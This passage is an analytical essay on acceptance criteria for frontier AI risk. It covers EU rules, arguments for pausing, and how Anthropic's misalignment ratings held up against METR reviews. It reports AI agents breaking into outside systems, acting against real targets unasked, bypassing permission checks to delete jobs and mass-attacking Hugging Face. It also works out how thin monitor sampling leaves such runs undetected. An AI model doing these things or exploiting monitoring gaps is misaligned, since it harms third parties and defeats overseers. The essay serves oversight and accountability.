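The choice of baseline is a further problem. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), a review from the University of Oxford's AI governance initiative and other institutions, reports that developers variously compare a new model with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's. The reviewers warn that total risk can rise unnoticed when the baseline keeps moving. Suppose the industry tolerates any model that is at most 10% riskier than the most dangerous one already on sale. After ten releases at that limit, the riskiest model is 1.1^10, or about 2.6, times as risky as the original, although every company could say that it added little. European transport regulators also use a comparison, but they require a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones, so the standard doesn't slip.

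### What European law asks for

The European Union has made acceptance criteria part of its regulation of AI. Its AI Act puts duties on the developers of the most advanced models, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives them one way to comply. Independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting of the code's safety and security chapter.

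The commitments in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* separate the steps that a word like "low" combines. A company that signs the chapter agrees to specify criteria for accepting "systemic risks", the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. It then determines whether its own model's risks are acceptable, uses that determination to decide whether to develop, sell or use the model, and puts in enough safeguards to keep the risks acceptable. According to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, signatories must also keep descriptions of their criteria and estimates of when their models might pass the highest risk tiers.

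Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that a company may show in other ways that it complies with the Act. The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, for example by requesting information or recalling a model.

Developers that sign the Code therefore commit to having a limit to compare the risk with, which Anthropic's August report lacked, but they set that limit themselves. Ziosi and colleagues point out that in American aviation a government agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Regulators can ask an AI developer to explain its limit, but the developer still makes the first judgement about how much danger the public should bear.

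Signatories also have to apply their criteria with a safety margin, to allow for abilities that improve after testing, tests that miss something, and safeguards that people get around. If a company sets its limit at 1 in 10,000 and thinks its estimate could be too low by a factor of ten, it would need an estimate of 1 in 100,000 or lower. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies' frameworks often include no margin.

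The review by Ziosi and colleagues also shows that much about the criteria remains unsettled. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead. A threshold marks the point where a harm becomes possible, but it leaves out how likely the harm is, how bad it would be and who is trying to cause it. The review lists tying the criteria to actual harms as an open problem.

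There is no agreed way to add up different dangers. In some industries, an operator may accept a new risk if it achieves an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. It is far from obvious that an AI developer could offset a greater danger of biological attack by making its model less discriminatory. Ziosi and colleagues say it is also unclear whether a single unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. Companies that weigh costs against benefits face a related problem, because the method works poorly under deep uncertainty and for harms that nobody can price. Some researchers want panels that include members of the public to help set the criteria. This would give people who bear the risk a role, but the panels would still need a trustworthy estimate of that risk.

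### The case for stopping or slowing

Many people who want AI development to stop agree with the companies that alignment is unsolved. They think the companies have drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the best-known version of this case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). It runs roughly as follows:

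1. Developers grow AI systems by training them and do not design their inner workings, so they cannot install the goals they want or read off the ones a system has.
2. Training rewards behaviour, and many different drives can produce the same behaviour during training. Evolution favoured ancestors who liked energy-rich food, and their descendants invented sweeteners with almost no energy in them.
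3. A system far more capable than people, with drives that differ from what its makers intended, would have no reason to keep people alive and would be able to defeat them.
4. Researchers can only practise on systems too weak to do this. Their methods must work the first time on a system that is strong enough, because nobody would survive to correct a mistake.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods, everyone will die. They call for an international treaty that would halt the work and have governments monitor large collections of AI chips.

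The fourth step is the most damaging to the argument for risk claims. A claim that stays open to revision is valuable when people can survive being wrong, but if the first serious error is fatal, there will be no chance to revise it. Anthropic was able to raise its misalignment rating after the summer's incidents because they were small.

The weak point is the authors' confidence. If nobody understands what training puts inside a network, it is hard to see how anyone could be nearly certain that the result will be lethal. Abilities may also grow gradually enough for researchers to learn from each stage. But the case for stopping does not need near-certainty. A 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Delay has a price as well, since roughly 60 million people die each year and advanced AI might save some of them. If it would prevent a tenth of those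 deaths, putting it off for a year would cost 6 million lives. The delay would still save lives on average if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than

6 million / 8 billion = 0.075%, or about 1 in 1,300

This sum leaves out future generations, and including them would favour delay further. It also assumes that delay reduces the risk, and it counts every life equally, whoever bears the risk. A person with an incurable illness might reasonably choose differently, even if they agreed with every probability here. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

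In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories, among them the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only after "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". They thus treated the public's acceptance of the risk as a separate condition from scientists' agreement about its size.

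A company cannot meet either condition by making an announcement about its own model, so there is little reason to worry here that strict demands lead companies to overclaim. But the conditions are hard to meet. The statement does not define consensus or buy-in, and scientists could hardly agree about a system nobody may build unless theory improved greatly or weaker systems proved a good guide. The statement's supporters can reply that people who want to build something so dangerous should have to meet these conditions, however hard that is.

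Amodei argued for a milder course in September 2026. He wants to slow the improvement of AI models without halting training, because AI has begun to speed up the building of its own successors and because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. No one was hurt in the attack, but he worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposes evaluators inside every leading company, then common standards and limits on speed among companies in democracies, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments.

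He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about deception or loss of control from the weak models of the time. He believes they can learn much more from today's models, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger. This is his deepest disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares, who doubt that lessons from systems too weak to defeat people will apply to systems that could. If they are right, slowing down would mostly delay the danger and produce little useful knowledge.

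According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei's proposal comes with the condition that no slowdown should let China overtake the United States and its allies. In his November essay he still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Anthropic itself would make that judgement. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that readers' reactions to the September essay ranged from calling it marketing ahead of Anthropic's share sale to saying its proposal went nowhere near far enough.

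### Whether one company's stop would lower the risk

The usual reply to demands that a company stop is that its rivals would carry on and might be less careful. Anthropic gave this reason for dropping its commitment to pause, and the five imaginary companies show when it holds. Suppose there are n companies, each with a small risk r of losing control of its model. The total is about n × r. If one stops and the risk at each of the others rises by a fraction x, the total becomes (n − 1) × r × (1 + x). Stopping makes matters worse only if

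(n − 1) × (1 + x) > n, or equivalently x > 1 / (n − 1)

With five companies, the remaining four would each have to become more than 25% riskier. That could happen if they gained the departing company's customers and staff, or if they no longer had a careful competitor to keep up with. With two companies, the survivor would have to become more than twice as risky. Alberto thinks two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate progress at the frontier. If so, the reply depends on a much larger reaction than its proponents usually spell out, although a third company might take the vacant place. Anthropic says in its policy that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while others race on without strong protections, "has not yet arisen".

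The company's theory of its own influence is also hard to reconcile with the reply. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, recruits people who admire it, and asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He says rivals then take much more interest in the practice. He also accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field. A company that influences its rivals this much cannot treat the risks they pose as unavoidable. If it held back, its rivals might do the same, or it might leave the field to people who care less, and nobody has good evidence about which effect would be larger.

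The reply works best against a single company stopping alone, which is not what the main advocates of a halt want. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that this would not be enough, and they want the treaty because they think it takes only one builder to kill everyone. It is less clear whether the companies could stop together. *Coordinated Pausing* sets out four arrangements, from voluntary pauses under public pressure, through a collective agreement and a shared auditor, to a legal duty to pause when tests find dangerous abilities. The paper calls the idea promising but warns that an agreement among competitors might break antitrust law. A government could largely remove that obstacle by imposing the pause itself.

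Governments have so far been less receptive than the companies to Amodei's call for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both endorsed it, though in Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* Musk expects research to continue and suggests that companies could withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about models that misbehave inside the company. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's leadership dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook". AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be good to begin with domestic regulation, which would control when AI systems above a given level of ability appear in one country.

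A badly designed pause could also backfire. *We're not ready*, an older post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a temporary ban on large training runs that lets developers keep improving their algorithms and accumulating hardware. When the ban ended, they could use all of it at once, and progress might be much faster than if nobody had paused. Rules that depended on companies' honesty might also drive the most worried people out of AI development and leave it to people who worry less. These are reasons to design a pause carefully, and they also apply to Amodei's slowdown.

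A company that accepts the whole reply still has not shown that the risk is acceptable. It has argued that the danger would be about as large without the company, which may excuse its own part. If it also thinks the total risk is too high, honesty requires it to say that the public faces a risk nobody should accept, that it cannot remove the risk by stopping alone, and that it would support rules forcing it and its rivals to stop.

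## How published risk claims have held up against reviews and incidents

A company that calls its risk claims revisable deserves credit for this only if it revises them when the evidence changes, especially when the news is bad. Anthropic rated the danger from misaligned models six times between October 2025 and September 2026, often enough to look for a pattern. METR reviewed several of these assessments, and incidents in 2026 tested some of the assurances behind them.

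### Six ratings in a year

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 gave the February rating. The table lists it and the others, with Anthropic's reasons for each.

| Date | Models | Rating | Main reasons | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, not fully negligible | No consistent dangerous goals, and too little skill for complex covert sabotage | Bowman and colleagues |
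| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | "Very low but not negligible" | Close to Opus 4.5, whose wide use had produced no warning signs | Anthropic |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than before | Much more capable, and used with more autonomy | Anthropic |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Very low | The detailed assessment, which the summary had misstated as "low" | Anthropic |
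| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low | Cybersecurity incidents that summer | rud.is |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Low | Uncertainty that remained after the incidents | Anthropic |

The rating has only gone up, partly because models have become more capable. In April, Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview seemed to be its best-aligned model but posed more risk than any before it because it could do more. The company concluded that safeguards have to improve faster as models improve, since keeping safeguards at the same standard would let the risk grow.

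The change between June and August is more informative because it concerns the same model. Anthropic rated the risk from Mythos 5 "very low" in its June system card and "low" 66 days later. The model had not changed, so the difference came from what Anthropic had learned. A well-calibrated forecaster should not be able to predict the direction of her next revision, because if she expected bad news she would already have raised her estimate. One upward revision may be bad luck, but a long run of them for models already in use would suggest that Anthropic's first ratings tend to be too low.

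The two ratings also cover somewhat different dangers, so they are only partly comparable. In February Anthropic included innocent mistakes that a model might make in high-stakes situations. In April it left out "honest mistakes" and counted harm that a model causes as a side effect of misaligned behaviour. The April assessment also dealt only with use inside Anthropic, because few customers had access to Mythos Preview, so it covered six routes to harm, down from eight in February.

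Anthropic has become faster at publishing. For the pilot report on Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) stopped collecting evidence on 20 August and finished the text on 26 October, 67 days later. The August 2026 report covered events up to 15 July and came out on 14 August, after 30 days. thezvi points out that even a month is long at the current pace. However, the report also used some evidence from after the cut-off. The test that did most to raise the rating took place between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic raised the rating within three weeks, before it had read the records of what its model did, even though the unread records gave it a reason to wait.

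Anthropic made all these revisions itself. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, it aims to have credible, independent outsiders review the Risk Reports. According to thezvi, the Long-Term Benefit Trust did not request such a review of the August report, though METR reviewed the misalignment part separately.

### The April correction

In the first version of its April 2026 assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it would need to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low, and added that "we also believe we have an achievable path to doing so". This claim covered all future models, so it was much larger than the rating, which described one model at that time.

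It drew public criticism at once. One critic argued that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had such a path if AI advanced as fast as Anthropic expected, taking "low" to mean less than a 2% chance of an existential catastrophe. The critic also suspected that many of the company's own staff did not believe the sentence, and thought that saying nothing about future risk would have been better than saying this. On 10 April, three days after publication, Anthropic changed the text:

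| Subject | 7 April | 10 April |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic can achieve | A path to keeping risks low | A path to "significant improvement" on the kinds of failure seen in Mythos Preview |
| Obstacles | No fundamental barriers | No fundamental barriers "at current and near-future capability levels" |
| Attempts to fool the monitoring of training | Described as a test of the monitoring system | Described as a test of one key component |

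In its changelog, Anthropic says it was clarifying which risks it had meant. That explains the narrower scope but not the change in goal. A developer that cuts a 10% risk to 5% has made a significant improvement, but the risk is still not low.

The episode is evidence both for and against the argument's second premise, that a revisable claim can be true. The original sentence was an overclaim, but Anthropic publicly withdrew it in three days and added a dated note of what it had changed. Companies rarely correct their statements about the future this way. The episode also complicates the third premise. In February, Anthropic had dropped its general promise to pause, and nobody was requiring it to have solved alignment, so neither the promise nor such a requirement explains the sentence. Companies may write hopeful sentences about their own prospects without that kind of pressure.

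Anthropic has corrected smaller errors in the same way. One day after releasing the Mythos Preview system card, it removed a quotation from Opus 4.6 that it had attributed to Mythos Preview. In June it admitted that it had described a change to one test's grading that it had not yet applied to the published scores. Neither correction affects a risk rating, but outsiders can see from the changelogs that the company rechecks its claims.

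People outside a company can also drop its hedges when they repeat its claims. In April, Anthropic concluded "with moderate confidence" that Mythos Preview had no unknown tendencies that would raise the risk. When Redwood Research quoted this conclusion to examine it, it left out "with moderate confidence." Redwood Research follows these documents closely, so less careful readers probably miss more of the hedges.

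The August report covers misalignment risk only from models that already exist. This avoids the overclaim made in April but leaves readers without a forecast. Thezvi would have liked the report to include what Anthropic expects next and which safeguards are on schedule.

### What METR accepted and disputed

METR's first review, of the pilot report on Opus 4, appeared the same day as the report, in October 2025. METR (2025) had read unredacted drafts and asked for further evidence that Anthropic has not published. It agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low and found the redactions justified on balance.

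METR disputed part of Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that this did not cover simple reasoning, such as noticing that a situation looks like a test or favouring a goal the model's developers would reject. The model might do a good deal of this "instinctual" reasoning without it being obvious in Anthropic's evaluations. METR therefore thought Anthropic might be overconfident about the model's inclinations and the reliability of Anthropic's monitoring. But METR considered significant hidden reasoning of this kind unlikely in a model as limited as Opus 4, and its confidence in the rating fell only slightly.

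Anthropic acted on the criticism. Bowman and colleagues say that drafting the report and working with the reviewers led them to substantially revise their account of the threats and to change how Anthropic trains its models, to make the models' written reasoning more faithful. They largely agreed with METR's review and a second one by an internal team, but not with every concern.

The next review, of the February report on Opus 4.6, again ended in agreement. METR (2026) accepted that the risk was "very low but not negligible" but called several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. Its main objection was to the alignment assessment. METR thought that evaluation awareness might have weakened the results, and the assessment had missed some minor misaligned behaviour that METR knew of, so it could have missed more. METR said it was more confident because people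 had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents.

How much those weeks prove depends on the question. Suppose that a model had an even chance of causing a catastrophe within a year, which would be an appalling risk. The chance of a quiet first six weeks would still be

0.5^(6/52) ≈ 92%

So a lack of incidents just after release is almost no evidence about catastrophe, but it is much better evidence about common failures and surprising abilities, since millions of users would soon run into those. METR also pointed to the absence of dramatic new demonstrations of the model's abilities.

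METR was harshest about a different danger, that AI might automate research and speed up its own development. Anthropic had covered it in the February Risk Report, the first under its new policy, and had called that risk very low too. The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees about whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several faults in it:

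- The lowest answer on offer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, every one of them would have chosen it.
- The survey's title and opening lines told employees that Anthropic would use their answers to decide whether the model had reached a higher danger level, and one table asked about abilities "we don't expect to see".
- Five employees at first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic followed up with those five, and not with the eleven who had given the reassuring one.
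- Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question.

METR thought the last statement was inaccurate and expected Anthropic to correct it. It did not suspect that the follow-up conversations had put strong pressure on anyone, though it had seen only summaries of them. It concluded that the report's evidence was inadequate and that it would probably have disagreed with the rating on that evidence alone. It still agreed with the rating, because its own tests and months of public use showed no sign that Opus 4.6 could automate research.

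In all three reviews, METR endorsed the rating but found fault with the argument for it. This is reassuring about the models of the time but less so about the method, because the conclusion held up for reasons outside the argument, and such reasons will not always be available. Nobody outside Anthropic uses Model 2, for example, so there are no months of public use to serve as evidence.

The reviews also arrive late. METR began the review on automated research on 6 March and finished it on 27 April, when Mythos Preview was already in use, and it noted that its conclusions did not apply to that model. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it requested no redactions. METR has since published *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers several companies and gave participants no right to approve the text. METR calls this a meaningful improvement but says it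 did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

### The incidents of 2026

Before the summer, critics of these assessments mostly had to argue that something might go wrong. Afterwards they could point to cases:

| Incident | How long the problem lasted or went unnoticed | How it came to light | Assurance it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations during Anthropic's tests | Faulty test setups dated back to April | A review of old records in July, after OpenAI's incident | Tests stay off the live internet |
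| Mythos 5 acted against real targets in a British government test | The test ran from 25 to 28 July | The testers reported it | Known misalignment does little harm |
| Contractors used Claude without the classifiers against biological weapons | Eleven months | Anthropic disclosed it in August | Stricter protections had been on since May 2025 |
| An agent deleted many jobs on one of Anthropic's computing clusters | Until the damage appeared | The damage itself | Monitoring would reveal serious misbehaviour |
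| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | About a week | Hugging Face disclosed the attack first | Agents under test are isolated |

Anthropic disclosed the break-ins on 30 July. Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reports that the models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Anthropic had been running faulty tests since April, so some of the evidence may already have been in its records when it rated the risk from Mythos 5 "very low" in June. It looked for such evidence only after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Thezvi contrasts this with Anthropic's argument that its monitoring would have revealed a seriously misaligned model, and asks whether the company is sure it would notice.

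Coverage is a large part of the answer. Anthropic's monitors read all of some kinds of internal traffic, such as the written reasoning of common coding agents, but only samples of others. The incidents that raised the rating happened, according to rud.is, in a category where the monitor reads 0.2% of the traffic. If the monitor samples whole runs, the chance that it reads at least one of three bad runs is

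1 − 0.998^3 ≈ 0.6%

If the developer samples each exchange separately, and every bad run contains 100 revealing exchanges, the chance of noticing rises to 1 − 0.998^300, or about 45%. In neither case could the developer reasonably expect to notice. Anthropic's argument from repeated attempts is sound only where monitoring covers most of what the model does.

The break-ins do not strictly refute Anthropic's April claim that, for most routes to harm, monitoring "would likely produce evidence of egregious activities" in employees' use of Mythos Preview. That claim did not cover cybersecurity tests of other models. In the same document, Anthropic warned that its sandboxes were sometimes misconfigured in ways that could let a model as capable as Mythos Preview escape. It also listed errors in its training, monitoring and security work, and said this standard of rigour would not be good enough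 for more capable models. Anthropic was right about these weaknesses but did not fix them in time.

The UK AI Security Institute, not Anthropic, ran the test that did most to change the rating. It ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, after removing their usual safeguards and deliberately connecting them to the internet. In ten runs, about 8%, a model acted against real targets without being asked to. Rud.is counts 19 separate actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, the model tried to slip harmful code into an open-source project, but targeted the wrong project. The 8% is not a rate for ordinary use, because ordinary users do not get a model in this state. The result still weakens the claim that known misalignment does little harm. Anthropic had described its models as overeager in pursuit of a task, and the test showed that,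 without the usual safeguards, overeagerness can lead to unrequested actions against real targets.

The classifier gap is the most direct contradiction of a published assurance. Anthropic declared its stricter protections active in May 2025, but from that month until April 2026, the biological classifiers blocked nothing in the traffic of the contractors who rate Claude's answers. About 50,000 people, vetted only by the firms that hired them, exchanged some 133 million messages with the models. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging of what the classifiers would have flagged, so Anthropic had no flagged messages to review. The February 2026 Risk Report came out during this gap. Anthropic has since changed its earlier rating of the risk from known biological and chemical weapons to a worse one, which rud.is calls a quiet retroactive downgrade.

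Anthropic later had another of its models search the transcripts it had kept. Apart from deliberate tests, the search flagged 62 transcripts and found no worrying misuse. The company also argued that real help with a biological weapon would take weeks of repeated contact. That argument is less reassuring than the search, because 50,000 people had 133 million exchanges, an average of about 2,700 each, so many of them must have had weeks of contact.

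In one small incident, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that ran without the normal permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes this agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but the company has no record to check because it did not log the employee's AI use. It has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the deletion, but its monitoring still does not cover every employee or every use of such clusters.

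OpenAI's incident was the largest. Its agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source, according to OpenAI (August 2026), *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. METR's investigation, published that August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents took part.

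Thezvi argues that this incident also exposes a gap in how Anthropic defines the danger. Anthropic leaves out honest mistakes and focuses on models that do harm through misaligned reasoning. He thinks much of the damage at OpenAI was incidental, including damage to the company's own training process, where safety research happens. If he is right, Anthropic's eight routes to harm omit some important ones, and its claim that the list is sufficient is weaker than it assumes when rating the risk. Anthropic could answer that a mass attack on another company is hardly an honest mistake, but the damage to OpenAI's training could occur without anyone planning it.

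### Which claims can be scored

None of these incidents was a catastrophe, so none of them shows that "very low" was wrong. The supporting claims are another matter, because they describe events that happen often enough to check:

| Claim | Made in | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter protections are on | May 2025 | Contractors used Claude without a key part of them for eleven months | Wrong for that traffic |
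| Wide use of earlier models would probably have shown warning signs of dangerous goals | February 2026 | No such goals came to light, but other serious behaviour went unnoticed for months | Weaker than it looked |
| Monitoring would probably reveal egregious behaviour inside the company | April 2026 | Anthropic learned of the deleted jobs from the damage | Doubtful where coverage is thin |
| Misconfigured sandboxes could let a capable model out | April 2026 | Models reached real systems from faulty test setups | Largely right |

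The verdicts are judgements, because Anthropic attached no number or deadline to any of the claims. With both, anyone could do the scoring. Suppose that a company gives a 90% chance that it will detect any serious incident itself within 30 days. Five incidents follow, and it detects one of them in time. A standard measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 that it did not:

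(0.1² + 4 × 0.9²) / 5 = 0.65

Lower scores are better. A company that had forecast 20% would have scored (0.8² + 4 × 0.2²) / 5 = 0.16. Its detection would have been just as poor, but it would have been far more honest about it.

The five incidents in the earlier table are the wrong data for this sum because they were included for having gone badly. Anthropic's monitoring sends about 50 records a week to its researchers for closer review, and the problems they catch early seldom make the news. A fair score needs a complete log of incidents. METR recommended better incident tracking in its first review, nine months before the summer's disclosures.

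Even a complete log of known incidents omits those nobody found. A developer could estimate how many were missed with a method ecologists use to count fish in a lake. Suppose that monitors find 12 incidents in a year, a separate review of old records finds 10, and 4 appear on both lists. The review found a third of the incidents the monitors found. If it also found a third of all incidents, its 10 imply a total of about 30. The two lists contain 18 different incidents, so about 12 remain undiscovered. This estimate is too low if both searches tend to miss the same incidents, which is likely when similar models do the searching. It would still be more informative than a statement that the monitors would probably notice incidents.

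Deliberate attacks are another way to test safeguards without waiting for an accident. A METR researcher spent three weeks in February and March trying to get past Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. METR reports that an Anthropic employee initiated the work, and METR would like to do the same with other companies. Repeating the exercise each year under the same conditions would show whether the monitoring is improving faster than the models.

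Rud.is goes further and calls the labels the least interesting part of the August report. It considers the accounts of what went wrong the useful parts, because they are specific claims about a real system that someone could disprove.

### What other developers publish

According to Bowman, the 2025 pilot was the first document from any leading developer that could reasonably be called a safety case for loss of control through misalignment. When it came out, he and his colleagues knew of nothing comparable from another company. METR's cross-company assessment has since covered some of the same ground for several developers.

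OpenAI reports on individual models. After the Hugging Face attack, it released its technical report on the same day that METR and Redwood Research published their findings. It also grades its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Axios reported in August that OpenAI was slowing the release of GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out the most serious grade, and on 1 September OpenAI gave the model that grade. Outsiders can test such a claim much sooner than a claim about catastrophe. Anthropic has no equivalent grade. Its Risk Reports don't rate offensive cyber ability, although cyber incidents did more than anything else to change its misalignment rating. Thezvi understands the reasoning that such attacks may not be catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks Anthropic has to deal with them in practice.

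Comparing the companies' records is hard because the most open company reveals the most evidence of its own failures. Most of the failures described here are public because Anthropic disclosed them, and it was not required to disclose all of them. Thezvi was sceptical of Risk Reports at first but changed his mind after reading this one. He had expected mistakes at least as bad, and was surprised that Anthropic chose to disclose them. Another developer with fewer known failures may have better safeguards, or it may have looked less carefully or published less. Outsiders could tell which explanation was right if every developer had to log the same kinds of incident and let the same reviewers search its records.
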